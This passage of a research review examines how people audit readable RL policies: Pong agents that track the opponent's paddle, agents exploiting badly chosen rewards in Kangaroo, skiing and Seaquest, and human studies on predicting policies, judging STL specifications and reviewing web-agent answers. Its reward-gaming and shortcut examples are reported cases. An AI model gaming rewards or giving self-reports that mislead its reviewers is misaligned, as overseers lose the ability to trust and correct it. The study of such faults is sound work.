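    when Ball.x > 0.05:
        when gap > −0.43 and Ball.x − Ball.y > −0.20: RIGHT
        otherwise: NOOP
```

The agent's paddle is on the right of the screen and the opponent's is on the left. The x coordinate increases to the right and y increases downwards, both on a rescaled range instead of in pixels. In this game, RIGHT moves the paddle up, LEFT moves it down and NOOP ("no operation") leaves it where it is.

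### A reading procedure

An auditor could read a program like this in five steps:

1. List the features that the rules use and the ones they ignore.
2. Start from each action that could do harm and trace every path that leads to it.
3. Look for branches that can never run.
4. Try values on both sides of each threshold.
5. Replay recorded episodes and watch the moments when each branch chooses the action.

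The Pong program uses the ball's horizontal position and the heights of the ball and both paddles. It uses no earlier positions, so it cannot determine which way the ball is moving. Someone who knows Pong would wonder why the program leaves out the ball's direction. They would also wonder why it uses the height of the opponent's paddle, because a player has to reach the ball wherever the opponent is.

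In Pong, the harm is a missed ball, so the auditor can look for paths that move the paddle away from the ball. One path near the top moves the paddle up when it is already well above the ball and the ball is far to the left. This may not matter, because the ball is still near the opponent and the paddle may have time to come back. The auditor can't tell from the rules alone whether it has enough time.

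For the third step, Marton and colleagues usefully define a path as redundant if earlier tests, or the possible range of the feature, already decide the answer to a test on it. The Pong program tests for −0.81 after testing for −0.59, and both answers to the second test are possible. If the two numbers were swapped, every state that reached the second test would pass it, and the NOOP after it would never run. A branch like that does no harm by itself, but an auditor might mistake it for a working safeguard. If only the range of a feature makes a branch unreachable, the auditor should also ask whether that range could change after deployment.

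The fourth step is odd because a small change in Enemy.y can reverse the paddle's direction even when the ball and the agent's own paddle are in the same positions. Suppose Ball.x is −0.3 and the gap is −0.5. The paddle moves down if Enemy.y is 0.25 but up if it is 0.26.

During the replay, it helps to log which branch chose each action. A branch that never runs in the recordings may be unreachable, or it may handle a rare emergency, so the auditor should try to construct a state that triggers it. Replaying ordinary games would not show why the test on the opponent's height matters. The opponent in Pong follows the ball, so testing its height nearly always gives the same result as testing the ball's height, and someone has to change the game to separate the two.

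These steps are manageable for six tests. For VIPER's 769-node Pong tree, software would have to do the first, third and fourth, and the auditor could trace only the paths to the most worrying actions.

### The Pong agents that watched the opponent

Delfosse and colleagues discovered the problem with the opponent's paddle while examining SCoBots, their agents that compute named relations between objects and choose actions with a decision tree. They trained one on Pong with all its features and used VIPER to copy its policy into a tree. They then highlighted the path through the tree for a single game state. The decision depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles, which suggested that the agent was largely ignoring the ball.

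This led Delfosse and colleagues to look more closely at the opponent, and they found that the game makes it follow the ball's height with a small delay. They let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames. The correlation was 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The opponent's paddle is therefore almost as good a guide as the ball. They suggest it may be more reliable, because the ball flickers on the screen.

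None of this was apparent from the agent's score, which averaged 17.2 in ordinary Pong, compared with 14.6 for a human player and −20.7 for random play. Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible but left it playing, and the agent's score fell to about the level of random play.

The same happened to deep networks that play from the screen's pixels. These networks had to be tested separately because the tree came from a different policy with different inputs. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect a network's choice, had made the networks look sound. The maps marked the ball and both paddles, as one might expect of a network aiming the ball past its opponent.

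Hiding the opponent is not an ideal test for a pixel network, which might fail simply because the screen looks unfamiliar. A "lazy opponent" gives a cleaner comparison. It stays visible but stands still after returning the ball, until the agent has hit the ball back. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, a collection of modified Atari games, report these average scores:

| Player | Ordinary Pong | Lazy opponent |
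|---|---|---|
| Network trained on ordinary Pong | 16.0 | −12.6 |
| Network trained with the lazy opponent | not reported | 18.1 |
| Human players | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Random play | not reported | −20.1 |

The first network went from winning comfortably to losing heavily, though it still did better than random play. The human players were poor at Pong but performed about the same in both versions. The second network's score shows that the changed game is not too hard to learn.

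To correct the SCoBot, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from its list of objects and trained it again. The new agent scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 before, a difference well within the variation between runs. An auditor who compared only these two scores could not tell which agent had the fault. The new agent's feature list also left out colours and several relations.

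The corrected agent could also play against the invisible opponent. This follows from its design, because it receives no information about the opponent and so gets the same inputs whether or not the opponent is visible. Its score in ordinary Pong is more informative because it shows that an agent can play well without knowing where the opponent is.

### Wrong goals and wrong rewards

Marton and colleagues describe a similar case with SYMPOL, their method for training a tree directly. The task, DistShift, is a small grid in which the agent must get past lava to reach a goal. During training, the goal is always in the top right corner and the lava never moves. The agent solved the task consistently, but its tree had no general rule for finding the goal. The agent kept an empty cell on its left, which in this grid amounts to following the wall, and avoided stepping into lava.

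Marton and colleagues then moved the goal and the lava, and the agent got stuck. Agents with policies that nobody could read got stuck too. After retraining with random positions, SYMPOL produced a tree that detects the goal and moves the agent into it, and this agent could solve the rearranged grids.

In Kangaroo, the fault was in the reward. Punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points than climbing up to rescue the young kangaroo, so the agents that Delfosse and colleagues trained tended to stay at the bottom and fight. Editing the policy would not remove the cause, because the same reward would apply in the next training run. The researchers added a reward for moving towards the young kangaroo, and the new agents completed the level. The average game score rose from 2,777 to 4,050.

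A new reward can introduce a new fault. In a skiing game, Delfosse and colleagues wanted the agent to pass between pairs of flags, so they added a reward based on its distance from them. The agent learned to stop between the flags, and the researchers had to add a reward for speed to get it moving again.

### Editing a program

The agents in these cases needed more training. INTERPRETER's developers wanted people to be able to correct a policy by changing its text. After removing unneeded features and duplicate actions, their method runs ten rounds of DAgger, with 10,000 steps per round and a fixed maximum number of leaves, and keeps the tree that performs best in play. It then writes each test as an if-else statement in ordinary Python and merges redundant branches. The whole process takes a few minutes. With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat their expert networks in six of eight Atari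 games. The developers then edited programs for three of the games:

| Game | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | New first line: if diver_0.x > 0, go up | At least one diver saved in 98.5% of cases, compared with 18.6% before |
| Pong | Ball.y instead of Enemy.y in one test | Same performance in ordinary Pong, and no drop with the lazy opponent |
| Tennis | Separate 32-node programs for the two sides of the net, with a test that picks one | Better than a single program with 32 or 64 nodes |

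The Seaquest edit also addresses a badly chosen reward. According to the game's manual, players should rescue divers, but the points come from shooting enemies, so the original program rarely brought divers to the surface. The line added in the edit comes first and overrides every rule below it, including those that respond to sharks. An auditor would want to know how long the edited submarine survives as well as how often it saves a diver.

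The small Pong edit removes the program's only reference to the opponent, but the edited branch still looks strange. While the ball is on the opponent's side, the program moves the paddle down if the ball is high and up if the ball is low, which often takes the paddle away from the ball. A careful reader might report this as a second fault, yet the program plays as well as before, perhaps because the paddle has time to return. Reading can therefore produce false alarms, and auditors need to run the program to find out which apparent faults matter.

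The people who edited the programs had also developed the method, so the results do not show that others could do the same. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* includes a study in which 19 machine-learning practitioners saw Pong policies from four methods and rated each one on scales such as trust and how easily they could correct it. They were told that they did not have to read the policies carefully, and were not asked to find a fault or make an edit.

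### Whether a test would have found the same faults

The people who found these faults had advantages that an ordinary auditor may lack. They knew the games well enough to recognise a wrong reason for acting. Anyone who has played Pong knows that the ball matters more than the opponent's paddle, but few people know what matters most in controlling a chemical plant. Some of the people who found the faults also knew what to look for. DistShift was designed to test for this kind of failure, and INTERPRETER's developers had already read about the fault in Pong. Delfosse worked on SCoBots, HackAtari and INTERPRETER, so the three papers are not independent discoveries of the Pong problem.

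Published cases are also a biased sample. A team that finds a surprising fault by reading a tree can write about it, but nobody can report a fault they don't know they missed. If ten teams read faulty policies and only one noticed the fault, the literature could still contain one success and no failures. Estimating how often readers miss faults requires controlled experiments in which the researchers know which policies are faulty.

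A behavioural test can find such faults without reading rules. The *HackAtari* paper retells an earlier example from CoinRun, a game in which the agent has to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved it, the agents still ran to the end. Delfosse and colleagues provide 50 such variations across 16 Atari games. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, a network's score fell from 2,312 to 456 when they changed the maze, while a network trained on the new maze scored 2,228.

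In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents on simpler versions of the games they had trained on. Unlike people, the agents did much worse on the simpler versions, across several training algorithms and network designs. The researchers conclude from these scores that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts.

Marton and colleagues argue that without a readable policy, people need external tools or complex test cases to detect faults like the one in DistShift. That example only weakly supports their argument, because moving the goal is one of the first things a tester might try. The argument is stronger for Pong, where few testers would think of freezing the opponent halfway through a rally unless they already had reason to be suspicious of its paddle. Reading the tree suggested that test, and the test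 confirmed the suspicion.

Reading the rules also helps after a test has failed. The lower score in Ms. Pac-Man suggests that the network had memorised a route, but it does not show what the network used to decide where to turn. In the Pong program, the opponent's height appears in one line, so an engineer knows what to change.

### Names and comments that mislead

People rely on names when they read a program, and a name can be wrong or unclear even if the program works perfectly. In the Pong program, RIGHT means up. The name comes from the Atari controls, and a reader who took it literally would misunderstand every action. The line added to the Seaquest program tests "diver_0", while other rules use "Diver_1" with a capital letter, and Python treats names with different capitals as different names. It is also unclear from the name "diver_0" whether the diver is already aboard the submarine,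 in which case going up makes sense, or still swimming, in which case going up could leave the diver behind.

Names and comments in programs written by language models can also misdescribe the code, as with the cheetah program's variable "vel", mentioned earlier, which holds positions. The usual search does not check that they match the code, and a misleading comment does not change the reward a program earns. Only a few programs are printed, too few to show how common such mismatches are.

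A comment can also state a purpose that the code may not achieve. In the moon lander program from Guo and colleagues, one line fires the main engine if the craft is near the ground and falling faster than 0.2. The comment next to it reads "ensure soft touchdown", but a soft touchdown also depends on the craft's speed, its height and the strength of the engine. The program succeeded in 70% of episodes, so "ensure" may be too strong.

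Another comment in that program leaves out a possible side effect. At middle altitude, a rule with the comment "correct rightward drift" fires the right engine. This rule comes before the rules that correct the craft's tilt, so if the craft is drifting right and tilting in the negative direction, the program fires the right engine, although its tilt rule would have fired the left one. Guo and colleagues print a simplified version of the program, so the full version may handle this case differently, but a reader who trusted the comment would not think to check.

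Asking a language model to explain the program may not solve the problem. The system INSIGHT uses a language model to explain policies written as polynomial equations, but *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* argues that these explanations probably draw more on what the model already knows about the task than on any understanding of the equations. A model that has read about Pong can easily write that the paddle follows the ball, and that explanation would have hidden the fault in the SCoBot.

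An auditor can reduce these risks by deleting the comments and replacing the names with neutral ones, such as "a" and "b", before working out what each rule does. The auditor can then check the original comments and names against the program's behavior. For a variable called "vel", the auditor could print its value during a replay and compare it with the change in position from one step to the next. A language model's explanation can be tested by swapping the ball and the opponent in the code. If the model still describes a sensible Pong player, its explanation is based on the game rather than the program.

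## Testing whether people can predict the agent from its rules

An auditor who misreads the rules will look for faults in the wrong places, so it makes sense to check first that readers can use the rules to predict what the agent will do. The standard check is forward simulation, in which a reader sees the rules and a state and predicts the action. The experimenter repeats this for several states and records how many answers were right, how long the reader took and how clear the reader found the policy.

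The share of correct answers means little without a baseline. Mountain Car has three actions, so random guessing gets about a third of the answers right. But someone told that the car has to rock back and forth might guess that it pushes in the direction of travel, and would then score 100% on the one-test tree without reading it. A fair test needs either a second group that sees the states without the rules, or states where the policy does something unexpected. The linear policy would suit the second option, since it coasts at position 0.3 while moving towards the flag.

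### What the rules are compared with

Silva and colleagues ran an early test of this kind with 15 people, using an online questionnaire. Each person traced three cart-pole policies by hand, for five states each. The policies were a hardened decision tree, a decision list (a tree in which every "yes" leads straight to an action) and a simplified neural network. Participants then rated statements such as "The model's logic is easy to follow" on a seven-point scale.

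People rated the tree and the list significantly higher, and finished both significantly faster, than the network. The order of the three times was similar from person to person. Silva and colleagues used a test that ranks each person's times, and its statistic was 26 out of a maximum of 30 for 15 people.

They asked readers for predictions but do not report how many were correct. This makes the times hard to interpret, because a reader who gives up and guesses also answers quickly. Cart-pole has only two actions, so a guesser would get at least four of the five states right about 19% of the time.

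The network used for comparison was also unusual. Silva and colleagues reduced each of its weights to one of two values to spare participants tedious arithmetic, and the network lacked the steps that switch a unit off when its sum is negative. Without those steps, a network of any depth is equivalent to one weighted sum per action, like the nine-number Mountain Car policy, so the experiment compared trees with a linear formula drawn as a network.

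The simplification made the network easier to trace, so participants would probably have done worse with the real one. When they saw the real network afterwards, they consistently said they would have abandoned the task. But the simplification also changed the network's behaviour, so understanding the simplified version would not have helped anyone audit the trained one. An auditor who wanted to know a network's action in one state would also run it on a computer. The experiment did not include the useful comparison, which is between an auditor who reads the tree and one who can query the network as often as they like.

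### Ratings and correct answers

A reader can trace five actions correctly without understanding what the agent does over a whole episode. To test this broader understanding, Bashir and colleagues showed people a program, asked them to rate its interpretability from 1 to 5, and then asked them to choose the video that best matched its behaviour. The rating always came first, so the videos could not influence it.

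The participants came from two computing departments in different countries. One group of 33 people read five programs for the grid world Karel the Robot:

| Karel task | Lines | Average rating | Chose the right video |
|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber: climb stairs to a marker | 5 | 4.25 | 75% |
| Maze: find a marker in a maze | 7 | 4.03 | 69% |
| FourCorners: put a marker in each corner | 12 | 2.94 | 56% |
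| Seeder: put a marker in every cell | 12 | 2.53 | 66% |
| TopOff: add a marker to each one in the bottom row | 14 | 3.09 | 31% |

The two short programs did better on both measures. Among the longer ones, the ratings did not match the answers. Readers gave Seeder the lowest rating but chose its video about as often as Maze's. They rated TopOff slightly above the other two long programs, yet fewer than a third identified its behaviour.

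Bashir and colleagues do not state how many videos each question offered, so the chance level is unknown. If every reader either knows the answer or guesses blindly, the share who know it is:

```
share who know = (share correct − chance) / (1 − chance)
```

With four videos, chance is 25%, and about 67% of the readers would have known the answer for StairClimber and 8% for TopOff. With only two videos, StairClimber's figure would fall to 50%. The percentages in the table fit 32 respondents better than 33, which would mean 10 of the 32 answered correctly for TopOff. Allowing for sampling error, the true share of correct answers for TopOff could be from about 18% to 45%. That range includes the chance level for three, four or five videos, so TopOff's readers may have been guessing.

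Scores also depend on how plausible the wrong videos are. A few participants said they could easily rule out some of the options for Seeder. If a question has four videos and two are obviously wrong, someone guessing between the other two will be right half the time, so some of Seeder's 66% may come from elimination.

#### Why TopOff may have been hard

The TopOff program, without its brackets, is:

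```
move
repeat 10 times
    if markersPresent
        while rightIsClear
            move
            move
        putMarker
        while not leftIsClear
            turnLeft
            move
            turnLeft
            move
            turnRight
    move
```

The robot starts in the bottom left corner and travels along the bottom row. The wall is always on its right and the open grid on its left, so "rightIsClear" is always false and "leftIsClear" is always true. Neither "while" loop starts. Nine of the 14 lines have no effect. The program moves along the row and adds a marker wherever it finds one.

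Readers who know this have to follow only five lines, as many as in StairClimber, while those who don't would expect the robot to turn and wander off, and might choose a video in which it does. Bashir and colleagues did not test this explanation, but if it is right, giving readers a map of the task or deleting code that never runs could improve their predictions.

#### Padding a program with useless code

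The other group, of 60 people, read programs for the strategy game MicroRTS. Bashir and colleagues added 12 lines to each of two 11-line programs without changing what the agent does. For example, one added line orders workers to train heavy units. Only a barracks can train those, so the game skips the line.

| MicroRTS program | Rating, original | Rating, padded | Right video, original | Right video, padded |
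|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.90 | 3.40 | 56% | 49% |
| Second | 3.90 | 3.19 | 59% | 40% |

The padding lowered the ratings significantly, but the differences in the choice of video were not statistically significant. Padding may still have reduced understanding. Accuracy fell for both programs, by 19 percentage points for the second, and each percentage has a margin of error of about 10 points. Everyone also saw both versions of each program, so a reader who recognised the original inside the padded one could have given the same answer twice, which would hide some of the effect.

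Even without padding, over 40% of answers were wrong for programs that readers rated nearly 4 out of 5. An audit team that asks its members only whether the rules are clear could easily be reassured by people who have misunderstood them.

### Watching the agent and reading about it

People can also learn what an agent does by watching it, so rules are worth reading only if they add to that. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 29 university students watched an animation of an agent in the simulated rescue task, without knowing its strategy, and predicted its next move. They then read an explanation, marked anything in it that seemed false or illogical, and predicted again.

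There were four kinds of explanation:

- the tests along the agent's path through a decision tree, in plain text
- prose that a language model wrote from that path
- prose that a language model wrote from a sample of the agent's states and actions, without the tree
- an explanation by a human expert

Prose based on the tree helped people predict significantly better than no explanation, the plain text of the path or prose based on the sample. Zhang and colleagues report the size of each advantage as an odds ratio. For a reader who would otherwise be right half the time, an odds ratio of 4 means being right 80% of the time, and a ratio of 14 means 93%. Unfortunately, the main text and the appendix attach the same three numbers to different comparisons:

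| Prose based on the tree, compared with | Odds ratio, main text | Odds ratio, appendix |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4.0 | 14.2 |
| Plain text of the path | 18.1 | 4.0 |
| Prose based on sampled behaviour | 14.2 | 18.1 |

All of the differences are significant with both the appendix's and the main text's figures, but the order matters for anyone who wants people to read rules. Dividing one odds ratio by another roughly compares the plain rules with no explanation, a comparison the paper does not test directly. With the appendix's figures, the plain rules multiply the odds of a correct prediction by about 3.5. With the main text's figures, they cut the odds to about a fifth, so people would have done better to watch the agent and ignore the rules.

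Prose explanations based on the sampled behaviour did worse than no explanation on both sets of figures, though only slightly on the appendix's, probably because they were often wrong. An expert checked 20 of them for cases where the agent was exploring but its next step could also have been a move towards rubble or a victim, and none gave the right strategy. GPT-4 described the agent as trying to rescue people because that is what a rescue robot is expected to do. When given the path through the tree, it named the strategy correctly in 18 of 20 cases.

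Yet when people compared these two kinds of prose, they had no significant preference. In interviews, some participants acknowledged that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but liked it as much or more because it could have been true of some other agent. Participants also preferred the expert's explanations to the prose based on the tree, although the two led to similar accuracy. Only one of these two led to a correct prediction in 16 cases, and the reported p-value corresponds to a split of 10 to 6. Sixteen cases are too few to show that the language model explains as well as an expert.

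Zhang and colleagues also conclude that people cannot reliably detect false statements in explanations. The participants' marks had no significant relation to the real errors, but the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.25 to about 10, so readers could be anywhere from poor to fairly good at spotting errors. An audit team would still be unwise to count on readers to catch them.

### Teaching a policy by example

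Some researchers teach people a policy through examples instead of rules. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) uses a technique from mathematics lessons, in which students explain and correct a wrong answer. The 39 participants, recruited online, learned how two robots move through small grids. One robot delivers a package and loses points for crossing mud, and the other can pick up a skateboard, which lowers the penalty for each step.

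Everyone watched the robots' best routes and took short tests with feedback. One group only predicted routes, another also explained its predictions, and a third explained and corrected a wrong route before giving its own. The wrong routes came from common mistakes in an earlier study. Mud appeared as yellow squares and other features as plain shapes, so nobody could predict a route just from knowing that robots avoid mud. Zhang and colleagues also changed the maps and the agents' icons in their experiment to avoid bias.

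In the final test, people predicted whole routes in new grids. Narayan counted the perfect routes and also calculated regret, which is the predicted route's total penalty minus the best route's. Suppose each step has a penalty of 1 and each muddy square adds 3. If the robot takes two extra steps to avoid one muddy square, a person who predicts the direct route has a regret of 1. Someone who predicts a route through three muddy squares has a much larger regret, although both predictions count as wrong on the first measure.

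The teaching method had no significant effect on either measure, in the immediate test or in a second test 24 to 36 hours later. People predicted the delivery robot's routes better, probably because the skateboard involves closer trade-offs between costs. In earlier experiments that Narayan summarises, Lee and colleagues found that feedback and a gradual increase in difficulty help, but that people seem to reach a limit on subtle policies.

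Narayan suggests that explaining one's reasoning and studying errors help people remember a policy. On average, those two groups improved between the tests while the first group got worse. But these differences were not significant, and only 8 to 12 people per group came back for the second test. Narayan estimates that settling the question would take at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40.

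Of the 25 people who wrote explanations, 15 reasoned mainly about the robot's penalty for each feature, and they generally predicted its behavior better than those who copied the demonstrations or restated the goal. A decision tree doesn't contain these penalties, so it can show that the robot goes around a muddy square, but not how long the detour would have to be before the robot crossed the mud instead.

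Reasoning from rewards worked here because both robots always took the best route for their rewards, but a trained agent may not. Someone who inferred from demonstrations that a Pong agent wants to hit the ball would predict it well in ordinary games but wrongly when the opponent stopped moving. Reading the tree could warn them, since it includes the opponent's height. Narayan had no group that read rules, so the experiment cannot show which approach prepares people better for unfamiliar situations.

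### Readers and policies in a real audit

Most of these readers were students or people recruited online, and no study recruited people who approve agents for use. Experience could change the results in either direction. The MicroRTS readers rated their own programming experience at 1.8 on average, and the Karel readers at 2.7, on a scale from 1 (beginner) to 4 (expert). The MicroRTS group rated its original programs higher than the Karel group rated the three long ones, but the groups read different programs in different languages, so we can infer little about the effect of experience. Both groups also read a tutorial and answered review questions first. An engineer who opens an unfamiliar program without that preparation might do worse, while one who knows the task well might notice at once that a loop can never start.

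The policies were also small. The longest program Bashir and colleagues showed participants had 23 lines, compared with about 60 for the Flappy Bird program and 769 nodes for VIPER's best Pong tree. Accuracy on TopOff was already poor at 14 lines, so there is little reason to expect people to predict much longer programs well.

The choice of states matters more with a larger tree. A full tree with six levels of tests has 64 leaves, so five states can reach at most 8% of them. If the states come from ordinary episodes, they will mostly test the common branches. An audit team could instead ask readers about at least one state for each branch that leads to a dangerous action.

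Detecting moderate differences takes more people than any of these experiments had. Averaged over the two MicroRTS programs, padding reduced correct answers from 57% to 44%. If separate groups read the original and padded versions, each group would need about 240 people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. Few audit teams could find that many suitable readers, but they only need to know whether their own readers can predict this particular agent. If a reader gets 10 of 20 well-chosen states wrong, the team already knows that this reader can't predict it reliably.

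## Testing whether people can tell safe rules from unsafe ones

A reader who can predict an agent's next action may still approve a dangerous policy. Predicting an action only requires applying the rules once to a single state. To approve the rules, the reader has to be sure that nothing they allow leads to harm, from any starting point and over any number of steps. Two experiments at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested whether people can judge this, using formulas in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for conditions on how quantities change over time.

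### Everything the rules allow

The experiments used two STL operators. G, for "globally", means that a condition always holds during a stated interval. F, for "finally", means that it holds at least once during the interval, so people usually read it as "eventually". A specification for Mountain Car could combine them:

```
G[0,200] (position > −1.2)  and  F[0,200] (position ≥ 0.5)
```

The first half requires the car to stay clear of the left-hand wall at every step from 0 to 200. The second half requires it to reach the flag at some point in that time. Engineers call the first kind of condition safety and the second kind liveness.

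The second half of the formula rules out runs in which the car idles in the valley, but it still allows the car to arrive at full speed. If the user wants a gentle arrival, the specification is invalid, although every symbol in it is correct. A reader can notice the problem only by imagining a run that satisfies the formula but that the user would not want.

One such run proves that a specification is unsafe, but a reader can't prove it safe by collecting good runs. If an agent on a grid can stay put or move in four directions, there are 5^30 possible sequences of 30 moves, or about 930 billion billion. That is too many to check one at a time, so the reader needs an argument that covers them all, such as "the formula keeps the agent two squares from the opponent, so the opponent can never catch it".

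Researchers often call such formulas interpretable because every symbol has a defined meaning. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) looked for evidence of this in papers published from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 that made the claim. Three cited relevant social science research, but none tested whether anyone besides its own authors could interpret the formulas.

### Capture the flag

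Siu and colleagues then ran an experiment of their own with 62 adults. They recruited volunteers from the general public and from research groups in formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Each person judged a random 30 of 60 cases. A case consisted of a map for a game of capture the flag and a specification for the blue team's plans. Blue has to fetch the flag and bring it home while avoiding any red agents, which never move. Participants chose one of three answers:

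- valid, because every plan that satisfies the specification wins
- invalid, because no plan can satisfy it
- invalid, because some plan satisfies it and still loses

Everyone first read an explanation of the notation and answered practice questions with feedback. Each correct answer in the test earned 67 cents.

On average, people got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%. Guessing at random among the three answers would get about 33%, but half of the 60 cases were valid, so answering "valid" every time would get 50% on average.

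Participants' scores had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Luck alone would produce only about 9 points with 30 questions, so some participants must have been much better at the task than others. An audit team might therefore benefit from testing its readers and choosing the best.

Each specification appeared as a raw formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. People tended to prefer the English text, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main obstacle. Length and nesting had no significant effect either, although people tended to make slightly more errors on the complex specifications. Even the longest specification had only 49 symbols.

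#### The bias towards approval

People usually judged specifications to be valid, even when they allowed blue to lose. The effect was significant and large for both valid and invalid specifications. In an audit, a bias toward approval is worse than a bias toward rejection, because approving a faulty policy may cause an accident, while rejecting a sound one wastes time.

Siu and colleagues suggest that readers may have stopped after finding one winning plan. Suppose a specification lets the blue agent pass a red agent on either side, but only the left side is safe. A reader who traces the left-hand route sees a win and answers "valid" without checking the right-hand one.

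Participants were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to help tell good answers from bad. The 13 people who knew formal methods well were very confident, and not significantly more so when they were right. They tended to score somewhat better than the others, with a correlation of 0.28 between familiarity and score. A reviewer's expertise is therefore weak evidence that a judgement is correct, and an expert's confidence adds little.

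### Drawing the agent's path

If readers stop at the first good plan, it might help to make them work through more examples. Hurley and colleagues tested this idea with 55 adults, who each judged ten specifications as valid or invalid. In their game, a blue agent has to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red agent.

One group only read the specifications. The other two had to draw paths that satisfied them, either three winning paths before answering "valid" or one losing path before answering "invalid". For one of these two groups, software rejected any path that broke the specification.

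| Group | Average correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing paths | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing paths, checked by software | 67% | 40 minutes |

Average accuracy across all groups was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Drawing took about twice as long. The differences in accuracy were not significant, but the groups were small, with about 14 people each after Hurley and colleagues excluded those who gave up. An experiment of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 16 points, so it could easily miss a real gain of 5 points.

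The drawings also show that people can reach a wrong answer from correct examples. In the group without software checks, 34% of the paths broke the specification. When a specification was invalid, paths that satisfied it were more common with wrong answers than with right ones. Someone could draw three winning paths that satisfied the specification and wrongly conclude that it was valid. If someone else correctly answered "invalid" because of a losing path that the specification did not allow, an audit that records only "approve" or "reject" would count that answer as a success.

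One participant used a better method, imagining a robot that wanted to get caught and checking whether the specification would let it. Hurley and colleagues think that people whose jobs involve finding loopholes, such as lawyers and compliance officers, might do better than experts in formal methods. They also suggest that software could show reviewers edge cases. STL makes this practical because a program can calculate the margin by which a path satisfies a formula and pick out the paths that barely satisfy it.

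The bias towards approval did not clearly recur in this experiment. People's accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications. Two of the three groups had to draw three paths to approve a specification and only one to reject it, which may have discouraged approval. Confidence was again a poor guide to accuracy. Hurley and colleagues found no significant difference between people's confidence in right and wrong answers in any group.

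### Why 45% and 65% are not comparable

The second experiment's higher score does not mean that its readers were better at the task:

| | Siu and colleagues | Hurley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 3 | 2 |
| Correct by blind guessing | 33% | 50% |
| Symbols per specification | 17 to 49 | 43 to 97 |
| Cases per person | 30 | 10 |
| Average correct | 45% | 65% |

A person who realised that a specification was invalid but chose the wrong reason got no credit when there were three answers, but would have been right with two. The games and the introductory lessons also differed, and Hurley and colleagues' analysis excluded eight people who gave up, which probably raised the average.

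The correction for guessing used earlier for video questions doesn't make these figures comparable either. It would turn 45% into about 18% who knew the answer, and 65% into 30%. But it assumes that people who don't know the answer choose evenly among the options, and the readers in the first experiment leaned towards "valid".

The readers in the study by Hurley and colleagues each answered ten questions and scored 65% on average. Luck alone would give those scores a standard deviation of about 15 points, which is what the study found, so the scores are no evidence that some readers were better than others. A team that wants to identify its best reviewers would need to give each of them more than ten cases.

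### Misreading "always" and "until"

People make some wrong judgements because they misread the formula. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied such errors in linear temporal logic (LTL), a related language whose basic operators have no numerical time limits. They became interested after a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

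They gave questions to students on a university logic course and to 29 researchers who had used or met LTL before. Many of the formulas described a panel of coloured lights. Three of the misreadings were:

| Formula | Misreading | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|
| If red is on, it is on again three steps later | This applies at every step | It applies only at the first step, because there is no "always" |
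| Red until green | Green may never come on | Green must come on eventually |
| Red until green | Red must go off when green comes on | Red may stay on |

A safety rule can lose nearly all its effect if "always" is missing. For example, without "always" in front, the formula "if the craft is near the ground, it is falling slowly" applies only at the first step, when a moon lander is still high up. The lander could later crash at full speed without violating the formula, and a reader who mentally added "always" would approve the formula anyway.

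When translating formulas into English, researchers got 15% of their answers wrong, and two groups of students got 23% and 24% wrong. Writing formulas was harder. The researchers got 28% wrong, and both groups of students got 47% wrong. These errors also matter for proofs by machine, because software checks the formula it receives even if the person who wrote it meant something else.

Misreading probably explains only part of the poor results with STL. Greenman's participants had all studied or used temporal logic, and they translated most formulas correctly. In the capture-the-flag experiment, the English versions removed the need to translate symbols but did not significantly improve accuracy. A reader can understand every clause and still not think of a plan that satisfies all of them but loses the game.

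Greenman and colleagues also asked participants whether particular sequences of states satisfied a formula. This is easier than judging every sequence that a formula allows, and when Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers, they found higher accuracy than in their own experiment. But they also found a similar weakness in one group of students, whose right answers did not significantly outnumber their wrong ones when the sequence broke the formula.

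### Reviewing the work of AI agents

Two studies from 2026 found related problems among people reviewing AI agents that browse the web or write code. The evidence is indirect because these reviewers judged finished work and did not read a policy, but they too had to decide whether to approve something that looked plausible.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied an agent that answers questions using a web browser. In their final experiment, 12 employees of a large technology company judged whether the agent's answers were correct. They saw the usual log of steps and screenshots for half of the tasks, and a new display for the rest that also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each.

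| | Usual log | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were correct | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Average confidence when a reviewer accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Each percentage covers 48 judgements, so the gain in accuracy is two judgements. The reported averages imply that reviewers caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. The entire gain came from two correct answers that reviewers rejected when they had only the usual log. The new display also made reviewers more confident in their mistaken judgements, though with 12 participants the size of that increase is very uncertain.

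The display's check marks relied on the agent's own account, a weakness that could also affect explanations of policies. If the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the display showed it as met. In an earlier experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, reviewers who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. Reviewers caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of that process, the lowest rate among three designs. They caught 65% with the best design, a list of requirements and assumptions, but the three designs used different tasks.

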